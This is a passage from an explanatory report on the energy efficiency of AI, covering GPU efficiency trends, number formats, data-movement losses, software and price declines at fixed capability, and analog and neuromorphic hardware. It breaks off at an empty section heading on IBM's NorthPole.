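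The measured growth rate also depends on the starting year. Efficiency at 16 bits rose sixfold in the year between the P100 and the V100, so average growth up to 2024 was 54% a year measured from the P100 but only 27% a year measured from the V100. This may help explain why Epoch AI's rates disagree, since a trend line that begins before 2017 includes that jump.

Nvidia's 2026 generation, Rubin, continues the pattern. The investment firm Wing reports in *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* that Rubin has at least 56 times the A100's speed on short numbers and 11 times its memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read its main memory. If a Rubin processor draws 2,000 W, five times as much as an A100, then for each joule it would perform about 11 times as many short-number operations but read only about twice as much data.

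### Where the gains came from

At 32 bits, the usual format for training AI in 2016, the P100 performed 3.5 × 10^10 operations per joule. The B200 performs about 250 times as many per joule at 4 bits. Nvidia's specifications make it possible to roughly break down that gain.

| Source of the gain, 2016 to 2024 | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 8 |
| Circuits specialised for AI | 4 |
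| Smaller transistors and other design changes | 8 |

The factor for shorter numbers comes from comparing each chip's speed at two number lengths. The P100 is twice as fast at 16 bits as at 32, and the B200 is four times as fast at 4 bits as at 16. Each chip's power rating is the same at both lengths, so going from 32 bits to 16 and then to 4 made the chips eight times as efficient.

The specialised circuits are tensor cores, which Nvidia introduced with the V100. A general-purpose processor has to fetch and interpret an instruction for each small piece of arithmetic. This can take tens of picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about one, according to estimates popularised by the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz. A tensor core multiplies whole grids of numbers with one instruction, which spreads the instruction's energy over many multiplications. The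 V100 performs 31 trillion 16-bit operations a second on its general-purpose circuits and 125 trillion on its tensor cores, which accounts for the factor of four.

The last factor is what remains after dividing the total by the other two. Smaller transistors can't account for all of it, because Nvidia also enlarged the tensor cores and improved the chips' layout during those years. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman estimates that chips' 16-bit speed has grown 36% a year and attributes this to both manufacturing and specialised design. Speed has grown faster than efficiency has recently because chips also draw more power than they used to.

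Shrinking transistors saves less energy than it once did. Until the mid-2000s, manufacturers lowered both the voltage and the capacitance of transistors with each generation. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) notes that voltage has effectively stopped falling, so further savings come from lower capacitance alone. This is one of the main reasons Koomey's law slowed down.

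The fourfold gain from tensor cores came from moving most of the arithmetic off general-purpose circuits. Nvidia could make that change only once, though later chips have larger and better tensor cores. The roughly 200-fold ceiling that Ho and colleagues calculated already includes further savings of this kind.

### Why numbers cannot keep getting shorter

Halving the number of bits used to store each value roughly doubles a chip's speed. The multiplier circuits shrink by more than half, but the circuits that add up results and move data shrink less.

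A supercomputer can run much faster when it uses fewer bits for each number. Lux, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee with more than 4,000 AMD processors, has a peak speed of 317 × 10^15 operations a second at 64 bits, 20 × 10^18 at 8 bits and 40 × 10^18 at 4 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). That makes it 126 times faster at 4 bits than at 64. The shorter length alone would explain a factor of 16, and most of the rest comes from AMD giving short numbers far more of the chip's circuitry. China's LineShine, the fastest supercomputer on the TOP500 list, has no AI accelerators and becomes only 3.6 times faster with shorter formats.

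The savings from shrinking number formats are nearly used up. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, and a 2-bit number has four. Engineers can make 4-bit numbers precise enough for many models by storing an extra scaling factor for each small group of them, but those factors also take up space. Epoch AI's 2026 guide concludes that the formats have little or no room left to shrink. Even if models could work with single bits, going from 4 bits to 1 would bring only about another fourfold gain. Anyone who forecasts by extending the growth in advertised 4-bit speed is therefore assuming a saving that chip designers can't repeat.

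### Why peak figures overstate efficiency

Most comparisons of AI chips use peak figures because chipmakers publish them. The *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025), for instance, plots the announced peak performance of commercial chips against their announced peak power. In real work, chips use more energy per operation than these figures indicate.

Much of the extra energy goes to moving data. Mamaluy and colleagues, several of whom work at Sandia National Laboratories, compared the energy used at each level of a digital AI system.

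| Event | Energy |
|---|---|
| One advanced transistor switches | 0.00003 to 0.00005 pJ |
| One multiplication and addition, logic only | 0.1 to 5 pJ |
| One number arrives from memory | up to hundreds of pJ |
| One operation, averaged over the whole system | 10 to 100 pJ |

The range for a whole system is far above the chip makers' figures. The H100's peak 16-bit performance, for example, works out to only 0.7 pJ per operation. Part of the difference may come from how many bits each number has. KAIROS, the most efficient supercomputer on the Green500, uses about 14 pJ per 64-bit operation.

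Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic. GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026* lists a memory bandwidth of 2.0 terabytes a second for the A100 and 3.35 for the H100, and SemiAnalysis lists 8 for the B200. Dividing each chip's rated power by its bandwidth gives about 25 pJ for each bit read on the A100, 26 on the H100 and 16 on the B200. These figures are upper limits, because they count all of the chip's rated power as memory power, and graphics processors often run well below their rated power while they wait for data. But they suggest that efficiency at reading memory rose only 1.6-fold between 2020 and 2024, or about 12% a year.

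This affects language models more than most programs. Wing estimates that a model writing text for a few users performs only one or two operations for each byte it reads, while the processor could perform two or three hundred in the same time. Processing more users' requests together narrows the gap, but until enough users share each read, faster arithmetic saves almost nothing. Nvidia's H200, for example, has the same arithmetic speed and power rating as the H100, so its FLOP per joule is identical. GMI Cloud cites Nvidia's claim that the H200 nevertheless runs one language model up to 1.9 times as fast, because it has more memory and can read it faster.

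Communication between chips lowers efficiency further. KAIROS and Germany's JUPITER Booster use the same Nvidia chips, but JUPITER draws more than 300 times as much power. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, JUPITER performs 63 billion FLOP per joule, about 14% less than KAIROS.

Large machines also spend part of their time waiting. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) reports that Lux achieved 221 × 10^15 operations a second on the TOP500 benchmark. That is 70% of its peak. The benchmark suits such machines well, and AI training usually achieves a smaller share of peak. Meta reported that its H100s ran at 38% to 43% of their peak while training its largest Llama 3 model in 2024.

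Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to cover the rest of each server, networking, cooling and other data-centre equipment, so the chips use 40% of the total. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Ritchie puts their share at 50% to 60% in the largest facilities. Mamaluy and colleagues use a smaller multiplier of 1.1 to 1.5, but it mainly covers cooling, power conversion and idle equipment.

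Together, these losses reduce an H100's efficiency to roughly a sixth of the advertised figure. The chip has a peak of 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, but achieves about 2.3 × 10^11 when it runs at 40% of its peak in a data centre where chips use 40% of the power. If the losses stay in proportion, they don't change how fast efficiency grows. Operators could also save energy by reducing them, but a data centre that gave all its power to its AI chips would be only 2.5 times as efficient as one where the chips get 40%.

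### Claims about tokens per joule

Since neither FLOP nor bandwidth measures everything that matters, chip makers often advertise how many tokens a model can produce per unit of energy. When Nvidia announced the generation of chips that includes the B200 in March 2024, it claimed that a rack of 72 linked processors could run a large language model on as little as 1/25 of the energy that H100s need.

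The specifications explain only a small part of that claim. Per joule, the B200 performs 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations as the H100 and reads 1.7 times as much data. If the B200 uses 4-bit numbers and the H100 uses 8-bit numbers, the B200 performs 3.2 times as many operations per joule. The rest probably comes from connecting many processors so closely that they work almost as one, and from testing them under conditions in which the older system does badly. "Up to" also means the figure is for the best case, which few customers will see.

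Software can distort such comparisons too. GMI Cloud, which rents out processors, says two identical groups of H100s can differ twofold in output depending on the software that runs the model. If a chipmaker tests a new chip with new software and an old chip with old software, the measured improvement comes from both the chip and the software.

Independent tests avoid some of these problems. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, runs a public benchmark of chips from several makers. In *About InferenceX*, it warns that companies often enter other benchmarks with software built specially for the test, which doesn't reflect ordinary use. Its own tests include long sessions with a coding agent, where memory matters a great deal.

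There is some evidence that chips are improving faster at running AI agents than their FLOP figures suggest. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that rates chips for inference by their memory and communication as well as their arithmetic. By this measure, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so agent capacity per unit of computing grew about 1.8-fold. If the power needed per unit of computing didn't rise, agents' energy efficiency improved by at least as much. But these figures cover only one year, and the index rates chips' theoretical performance without measuring their electricity use.

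### How long further gains would take

If efficiency grows by a constant percentage each year, the time needed for a given gain is the logarithm of the gain divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If efficiency grows 1.4-fold a year, a 10-fold gain takes ln 10 / ln 1.4, or 6.8 years. The table gives the times for other growth rates.

| Yearly growth | Basis | 10-fold | 100-fold | 200-fold |
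|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Koomey's law before 2000 | 5 years | 11 years | 12 years |
| 40% | Epoch AI's yearly rate | 7 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 29% | Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.7 years | 9 years | 18 years | 21 years |
| 26% | Earlier Epoch AI study, fixed 32-bit format | 10 years | 20 years | 23 years |
| 12% | Data read per joule, A100 to B200 | 20 years | 39 years | 45 years |

The 29% rate is the best of these for estimating when conventional chips might reach their efficiency ceiling. Ho and colleagues calculated that ceiling for a fixed number format, so the rate shouldn't include gains from shorter numbers, and 29% is close to what Nvidia's processors have achieved at 16 bits since 2017. The ceiling is 207 times the efficiency of the H100, which went on sale in 2022. Chips would reach it in about 2043 if efficiency grew 29% a year, or in about 2038 at 40%.

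The limit on chips' energy efficiency is at least as uncertain as the growth rate. Ho and colleagues put it at a 40- to 1,000-fold improvement, which chips would reach between about 2036 and 2049 if efficiency grew 29% a year. Growth might slow well before then, as designers use up the easier improvements. For work that depends mainly on reading memory, even a 10-fold gain could take 20 years at the recent pace.

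The US Department of Energy aims to make microelectronics 100 times as efficient in ten years and 1,000 times as efficient in twenty, according to a roadmap cited by Mamaluy and colleagues. To meet the ten-year target, efficiency would have to grow 58% a year, slightly faster than under Koomey's law before 2000. The twenty-year target requires 41% a year, which is close to Epoch AI's higher estimate, but it would take chips well past the 207-fold ceiling. Mamaluy and colleagues doubt that better digital transistors alone could achieve this, because each multiplication would still require thousands of transistors to switch.

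## How fast the energy for a given capability falls

AI chips become perhaps 30% to 40% more energy efficient each year, but developers can also save energy by changing the model or the software that runs it. People who expect large savings often say that a capability takes a lot of energy when an AI system first reaches it and much less soon afterwards. Researchers could test this directly by choosing a fixed capability, such as a certain exam score, and measuring each year the least energy a system needs to reach it. Few such series have been published, and most of the evidence covers related measures, such as correct answers per watt, energy per chatbot request, computation or price.

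### Where the software savings come from

Better training lets a small model match a larger one. In 2022 researchers at the AI company DeepMind trained a language model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, with about as much computation as they had used for an earlier model with 280 billion. They trained Chinchilla on more text, and it scored higher on most tests. Because it had a quarter of the parameters, it needed a quarter as much arithmetic to write the same amount of text.

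Developers can also use a large model to train a small one, a method called distillation. Ordinary text gives the small model only the correct next word, while the large model gives it a probability for every possible next word. After "The capital of Australia is", the large model might give 95% to Canberra and 3% to Sydney, so the small model also learns which mistakes are plausible. Google makes the smaller versions of its Gemini models this way, according to *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Distillation needs a capable large model to start from, which is one reason to expect the energy needed for a capability to fall soon after that capability first appears.

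Mixture-of-experts models save energy by using only some of their parameters for each token. Mixtral 8x7B, a 2023 model, has 47 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion at a time, so it does a little over a quarter of the arithmetic it would do using all of them. Elsworth and colleagues put the reduction in computation and data transfer from this design at 10- to 100-fold. The saving at a fixed capability is smaller, because a model that used all 47 billion for every token would probably perform better. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that, among models anyone can download, mixture-of-experts models were often the cheapest way to get high scores, while ordinary models were cheapest for the lowest scores.

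Running a model with fewer bits per number saves energy but lowers accuracy. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tested eight models and found that going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers cut energy use 3- to 3.5-fold. Accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points each time they halved the number of bits. A developer can make up for the lost accuracy by using a larger model. On a set of graduate-level questions, a 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits scored 49.0%, and a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits scored 48.5%. The larger model also took up less memory, 7 gigabytes against 8.

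The software that runs a finished model for users can save energy in other ways besides batching. Speculative decoding reduces how often a large model has to fetch its parameters. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large one checks them all at once. If four predictions are right, the large model produces four tokens for about the energy of fetching its parameters once. Operators can also store the results of processing earlier text, so the model doesn't repeat that work for each new token.

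Another option is to send each request to the smallest model that can answer it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80 million requests, using four small models on desktop computers and a large one in a data centre. Choosing correctly every time would have cut energy use by 80% compared with sending everything to the large model, and choosing correctly 80% of the time would have cut it by 64%.

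### Correct answers per watt

Saad-Falcon and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, also measured how models and chips improved together. They collected about a million requests, half from real ChatGPT conversations and half from a set of reasoning questions, plus 38,500 exam questions. For the conversations, they counted an answer as correct if an AI judge rated it at least as good as one from a much larger model. They gave the models one request at a time and read the chips' power use from built-in sensors, which can be off by 10% to 15%.

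They then divided the share of correct answers by the average power in watts. For each year, the table shows the best model small enough for a desktop computer, running on a chip the researchers chose to represent that year. The power figures are calculated from the other two columns.

| Year | Model and chip | Correct answers | Power | Accuracy per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B on Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 293 W | 0.0008 |
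| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B on Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 271 W | 0.0018 |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B on Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 171 W | 0.0042 |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years, or 2.3-fold a year. The researchers attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better chips. But the factor of 3.1 is the rise in correct answers from 23.2% to 71.3%, not the fall in the energy needed to reach a given accuracy. To answer 23.2% of the questions correctly, a 2025 model could need far less than a third of the energy a 2023 model used. The chip comparison also covers more than two years of progress, because by 2019 Nvidia was already selling the chip used for the 2023 figure.

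Accuracy per watt also doesn't account for how long an answer takes. Running the same small model, an iPhone 16 Pro had about seven times the accuracy per watt of an Apple desktop computer, but it took 37 seconds per answer instead of 3.5. Measured per joule, the phone's advantage was only about twofold.

In a 2026 revision of the paper, Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that accuracy per joule rose 18-fold in the 16 months to August 2025. They attribute about a factor of 3 to models and 5.9 to chips. The chip factor looks too high to be a general trend, because it amounts to nearly a fourfold gain each year, and that annual percentage growth is about ten times what chip specifications suggest. The chips in this comparison ranged from Nvidia's A100 to its H200, which can read only about 1.8 times as much data per joule as the A100. Much of the chip gain probably came from how well the software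 used each chip, or from which models the researchers paired with which chips.

Two of their results come closer to holding capability fixed. Llama 3.1, released in 2024, got 48.7% of the answers right with 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B, released in 2025, got about 49% with half as many parameters, so it needed about half the arithmetic per token. The energy per answer may have fallen by less than half, though, because the researchers let Qwen models write out their reasoning on the harder questions, which takes more tokens.

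### Google's median request

Elsworth and colleagues at Google have published the most detailed figures for a chatbot in ordinary use. They measured the electricity used by the machines that run Gemini, divided it by the number of requests, and found that the median text request in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. A brain uses that much energy in 43 seconds, and a whole body in about 9. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, ordinary processors and memory 0.06, idle machines 0.02, and data-centre equipment such as cooling another 0.02. The total does not include training.

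Google reports that the energy used by its median request fell 33-fold in a year. It attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping the machines busier, which together account for nearly all of the drop. If these figures are right, the median request in May 2024 used about 8 watt-hours. That is more than twice a well-known 2023 estimate for ChatGPT, so Google may have started from an unusually inefficient system.

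Google's method of calculating the median can also exaggerate a fall. Google ranks its models by their average energy per request, finds the one that handles the middle request, and reports that model's average. Suppose a company has one model that uses 8 watt-hours per request and another that uses 0.24. If the first model handles 60% of requests, the median is 8 watt-hours. If its share drops to 40%, the median becomes 0.24, a 33-fold fall, even though the company's average energy per request falls by only about a third. Google doesn't say how much of its own fall came from moving requests to smaller models.

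Google also didn't hold the quality of the answers or the difficulty of the requests fixed. The answers probably improved over the year, which would mean energy at a fixed quality fell even faster. But people may have started asking easier questions. Mytton points out in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google doesn't precisely define what counts as a prompt. No independent party has verified the data, according to TechRadar's *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*.

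Google's 2026 environmental report repeats the 33-fold figure, according to The Heart of Tech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*. One year's fall from a high starting point is weak evidence of how fast energy use will fall in later years. A second 33-fold fall would have brought the median request down to 26 joules, about what a person's body uses in the time it takes to say one word.

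### Estimates from computation

Other researchers have estimated gains in algorithmic efficiency, which are reductions in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. In 2024 a team from Epoch AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed level had halved about every eight months since 2012. That is almost a threefold fall each year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.3. Epoch AI later estimated a sixfold yearly fall, also with wide uncertainty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, has estimated a yearly fall of 16- to 60-fold. MIRI was estimating how quickly developers can match a capability that a leading model already has, which is easier than reaching it first because developers who are catching up can use distillation.

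These figures are for training, and the energy needed to run a model usually falls more slowly. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. Developers have tended to increase the two together, so the number of parameters grows with the square root of training computation, as Gundlach and colleagues note. A method that cuts training computation ninefold would then cut the model's size, and the arithmetic for each token, only threefold.

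| Estimate | Yearly fall in training computation | Implied yearly fall in computation per token |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI and MIT, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Epoch AI, later estimate | 6-fold | 2.4-fold |
| MIRI, low | 16-fold | 4-fold |
| MIRI, high | 60-fold | 7.7-fold |

The estimates differ much less once converted in this way. The conversion is only approximate, because developers can train a small model on extra text instead of using a larger one that takes more computing to run. It also assumes that each answer takes the same number of tokens, which is often false for models that write out their reasoning.

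### Prices at fixed performance

Companies publish prices much more often than energy figures, so prices give the longest record of what it costs to reach a given score. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT used the Internet Archive to recover old price lists for April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated the cost of a whole test by multiplying each model's prices by the number of tokens it used, because a newer model may cost less per token but use many more tokens.

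They used three tests. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, AIME has competition mathematics and SWE-bench Verified has software problems. For each test they fitted a trend of the form

log(price) = a + b × (score, rescaled) + c × (time)

where c shows how fast the price changes when the score stays the same. They included only models that, when released, offered a better score or a lower price than anything before them. The ranges in the table are 90% confidence intervals.

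| Test | Yearly price fall | Range | Downloadable models only | After removing cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | too few models | too few models |

From these results, Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the price of a given score falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. The price fell fastest for the newest capabilities, dropping 31-fold a year among models with the highest GPQA-Diamond scores, compared with 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. On AIME, a model that cost 10 cents to test could match the score that a model costing $1 to test had achieved about three months earlier. This supports the claim that a capability becomes cheap soon after it appears, though the evidence is about price rather than energy.

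But price is a poor measure of energy use, mainly because electricity makes up so little of the price. Couch's coding agents used an estimated 1.3 kilowatt-hours on a day's work priced at about $17.50. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity cost 13 cents, less than 1% of the price. A company could cut its prices tenfold without saving any energy, for instance by accepting lower profits, or make its models ten times as energy efficient and charge the same. Prices can also fall because chips become cheaper without becoming more efficient, or rise because a provider charges extra for fast answers.

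The last two columns of the table remove some of these effects. Any company can run a downloadable model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Most of that cost is chip time, and a model that needs half as much chip time also uses roughly half the energy. Gundlach and colleagues then divided the yearly fall in price by the yearly fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about threefold a year, which they attribute to software.

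This threefold figure is probably the best available guide to how much energy software improvements save. If chips also become about 30% more energy efficient each year, the energy needed for a given score falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold saving takes about 20 months and a thousandfold saving five years. The estimate is rough because the confidence intervals for the software gain run from about 1.4- to 8-fold a year and the data cover only 19 months. The software gain on GPQA-Diamond disappeared when the analysis included all downloadable models instead of only those that were the best value at the time, so the threefold figure applies to a buyer who keeps switching to the most economical model.

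Gundlach and colleagues compare their result with the 3.1-fold model improvement that Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured, but the two results don't really confirm each other. The 3.1-fold gain took two years, or about 1.8-fold a year, and it reflects more correct answers rather than less energy for the same score.

### From $3,000 to 52 cents

The most dramatic case is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles designed by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5%. Gundlach and colleagues put its cost at about $3,000 per task. By March 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per task, so the cost fell almost 5,800-fold in about 15 months.

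Much of this fall came from OpenAI's extravagant use of computation in the test, where o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle to score 87.5%. With only six attempts, it scored 75.7% using about 1/172 as much computation, which would have cost around $17 per task at the same rates. From $17, the price fell about 33-fold by March 2026, or 16-fold a year, while the score rose by 22 points. This is still faster than the 5- to 10-fold yearly fall on other tests.

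The $3,000 is an estimate, since OpenAI never sold access to the preview, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, later suggested the true cost might have been ten times higher. Energy use probably also fell a lot in this case. The model writes a long stretch of reasoning for each attempt, so a system that needs a few attempts instead of a thousand uses far less electricity.

A person may still use less energy on these puzzles. If Google's model used as much energy per dollar as Couch estimated for Anthropic's, $0.52 of use would take about 39 watt-hours. Someone who solved a puzzle in five minutes would use about 8 watt-hours, counting the whole body. The comparison could easily be wrong by a factor of five, because the two companies may charge different amounts for the same energy use.

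The cost of reasoning in general may also be falling more slowly than the cost of solving ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Chollet published many of the puzzles in 2019, so developers have had years to train models on them and on similar ones. A model trained on a type of puzzle needs fewer attempts to solve it, but may be no more efficient at solving unfamiliar problems.

### Rising energy use at the frontier

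The best available performance is becoming more expensive, even as each existing capability becomes cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their three tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because leading models had become larger and wrote more reasoning before answering. To show how both trends can hold, they give an example in which the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, so the best score costs ten times as much.

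Some of the progress on tests comes from using more computation. On GPQA-Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of running the test constant. The effect was much smaller on AIME and SWE-bench Verified, where the best scores rose 12% to 14% faster than scores adjusted for cost. The researchers suggest that additional training improved mathematics and coding without making each answer more expensive.

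These are also prices, but longer reasoning and larger models use more energy as well as cost more. Agents add to the energy use because they call a model many times for each request. If the first AI able to do a skilled person's job relies on these methods, it will probably use far more energy per task than today's chatbots, and the savings will come later.

The size of those savings depends on what counts as the same capability. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested both GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable model that uses fewer than 20 billion parameters at a time, and Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In ordinary conversations, 89% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were rated at least as good as the reference, compared with 90% of Gemini's. On graduate-level exam questions, GPT-OSS-120B scored 51.5% and Gemini 66.5%. Someone who looked only at the conversation results would conclude that the smaller model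 had the same capability for much less energy.

Gundlach and colleagues used three tests, and their evidence is thinnest for the one that most resembles a job, SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix problems in real software. The trend for this test relies on 13 data points. Its confidence interval runs from a 32-fold yearly fall in price to an increase of almost 50%, so the price of this kind of work may not have fallen at all.

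## Hardware built on other principles

If conventional chips keep improving at their recent pace, they could reach their limit, a further 200-fold gain in efficiency, by about 2043. People who expect larger savings therefore look to machines that work differently. Some compute with continuous currents, light or random noise. Others keep digital transistors but move much less data.

Researchers measure such hardware at three scales: a single device, such as one memory cell; a whole chip doing a small task, such as recognising pictures; and a complete system, including servers and fans, running a large language model. They sometimes report thousandfold or even millionfold energy savings for single devices, but the few measurements of complete systems show nothing close to that.

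### From a device to a system

When one part of a system becomes more efficient, the rest of the system still uses as much energy as before. If the part uses a share f of the energy and becomes s times as efficient, the total falls by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If arithmetic takes 20% of a system's energy and a new device does it with a thousandth of the energy, the other 80% is unchanged. The system still uses 80.02% of its original energy, so it becomes only 1.25 times more efficient. The table shows the result for other shares.

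| Share of energy that the part uses | Total saving if the part becomes 10 times as efficient | Total saving if it becomes 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2-fold | 1.25-fold |
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 90% | 5.3-fold | 9.9-fold |
| 99% | 9.2-fold | 91-fold |

To make a whole system 1,000 times as efficient, engineers would have to improve the parts that use at least 99.9% of its energy. Replacing one component would achieve far less. In Google's figures for Gemini, the AI chips used 0.14 of the 0.24 watt-hours for the median request. Chips that needed no energy would have cut the total by a factor of about 2.4, or slightly more because they would also need no cooling. Mamaluy and colleagues cite estimates that transistors and the wires between them each account for up to about half of a chip's energy use, so transistors that used no energy would cut it by about half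 at most.

### Analog computing inside memory

Analog in-memory chips are meant to save energy on both arithmetic and memory access. They store each parameter as the conductance of a memory cell, which is how easily current flows through it. The cells form a grid, and the chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows. The current through each cell is the voltage multiplied by the conductance, and the currents in a column add up on their shared wire. For example, voltages of 0.1 and 0.2 V across cells of 3 and 4 microsiemens produce 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 microamps. The grid has done two multiplications and an addition without fetching a parameter, whereas a digital circuit would switch thousands of transistors to do the same arithmetic.

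IBM's HERMES chip has 64 such grids, made of a material that stores values in its mix of crystalline and glassy regions. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, an April 2026 review by Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, lists the chip's efficiency as 9.8 trillion operations per joule in its fastest mode and 2.5 trillion in a more precise one. It lists 5.7 trillion for Nvidia's H100, but that figure applies only when half of a model's parameters are zero. Otherwise the H100 performs 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, so HERMES is slightly less efficient in its more precise mode and about 3.5 times as efficient in its fastest. Even in its fastest mode, HERMES performs only about a thirtieth as many operations per second as the H100.

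Another chip, NeuRRAM, stores parameters in memory cells whose electrical resistance can be changed. Stanford University describes it as one of the first chips with a large amount of this kind of memory whose results were measured entirely on the hardware. In 2022 it classified small pictures with 85.7% accuracy. Its developers found it about twice as energy efficient as earlier in-memory chips, but that doesn't show how it would compare with a graphics processor.

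The main obstacle is that analog values are imprecise. Two cells set to the same conductance differ slightly, and both drift over time. Designers can recalibrate the cells or train models to tolerate the errors, but either takes extra work and energy. The chip also has to convert numbers to voltages, then convert the resulting currents back to numbers. For newer materials, the small size of the grids is another problem. Katti and colleagues describe a working 128-by-128 grid of cells made from a promising compound of aluminium, scandium and nitrogen. With one parameter per cell, a trillion-parameter model would need about 60 million of these grids.

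### The Cambridge memristor

A memristor is a component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it, so it can store a parameter without power. *HfO2-based memristive synapses with asymmetrically extended p-n heterointerfaces* (Bakhit, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes one based on hafnium oxide. Most memristors of this type switch by growing and breaking a tiny conducting filament, which makes them unpredictable. The new device's resistance changes smoothly at the boundary between two layers and has hundreds of stable levels.

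New Atlas' *Brain-inspired chip could reduce AI energy use by 70%* presented this device as a way to save energy across AI as a whole. The figure came from a University of Cambridge press release, *New computer chip material inspired by the human brain*, which gives 70% as the most that neuromorphic computing in general could save. Nobody had measured that saving with the new memristor. Dumé (2026), in *Memristive synapses could reduce AI energy consumption*, reports that the researchers still had to build large arrays of the devices, so there was no chip to test.

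The researchers did measure a switching current about a million times lower than in some conventional oxide memristors. This compares one experimental device with others of the same kind, not with the processors that run AI today. A lower switching current also mainly reduces the energy needed to write a parameter, while running a finished model mostly involves reading parameters that stay the same. Even a 70% energy saving for a whole system would make it only about 3.3 times as efficient.

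The device also holds its state for only about a day, so an operator would have to keep rewriting the model. It lasts for tens of thousands of switching cycles, but training can adjust each parameter hundreds of thousands of times. Making it requires temperatures of about 700°C, which is too hot for standard chip manufacturing. Bakhit calls this the main challenge and says the work is at an early stage.

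### Intel's Loihi 2

Neuromorphic chips that use ordinary digital transistors are closer to the market, but Mamaluy and colleagues point out that the limits of the transistors still apply. These chips save energy by skipping unnecessary work and keeping memory close to the circuits that use it, so the saving depends on the task.

Loihi 2, a research chip from Intel, has 120 small cores, each with its own memory. Its artificial neurons send signals only when they have something to pass on. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a language model with 370 million parameters to run on the chip. Apart from a shared scaling factor, most of the parameters are −1, 0 or +1, so the chip can add, subtract or do nothing instead of multiplying. The model also keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back at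 every earlier token, so its energy per token doesn't rise as the text gets longer.

Abreu and colleagues estimated that Loihi 2 used 0.41 joules for each token it wrote when serving one request at a time. A conventional model of similar size used 1.8 to 3 times as much, 0.72 to 1.2 joules, on an Nvidia Jetson, a small processor for robots and other devices outside data centres. An H100 running the redesigned model for a single user needed about 10 joules for each token it wrote. It used far less energy per token when reading long texts, because it can process many of their tokens at once. Reading took 0.9 thousandths of a joule per token, a quarter of Loihi 2's figure.

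The models weren't equally capable, either. The redesigned one averaged 39.6% on six language tests where guessing would score about 33%. A conventional model with 500 million parameters scored 51.1% and used 0.79 to 1.2 joules per token on the Jetson, so some of Loihi 2's advantage came from running a weaker model. Abreu and colleagues call their results preliminary and expect hardware optimisations to save more energy.

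Scaling such chips up to the size of a brain would take a lot of power. Dickman (2025) writes in *Neuromorphic computing* that the largest neuromorphic computers have just over a billion neurons and a little more than 100 billion synapses, about a thousandth of the brain's 100 trillion. One of these computers, Intel's Hala Point, draws up to 2,600 W, so enough copies to match the brain's synapses would draw about 2 megawatts.

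Dickman also describes a much more ambitious design, which exists only as a calculation. Researchers at US government laboratories and a university calculate that a machine with as many neurons as the human cortex could run on 10 kilowatts at 250,000 to a million times the brain's speed. It would therefore use 500 to 2,000 times less energy than the brain for the same amount of processing.

### IBM's NorthPole

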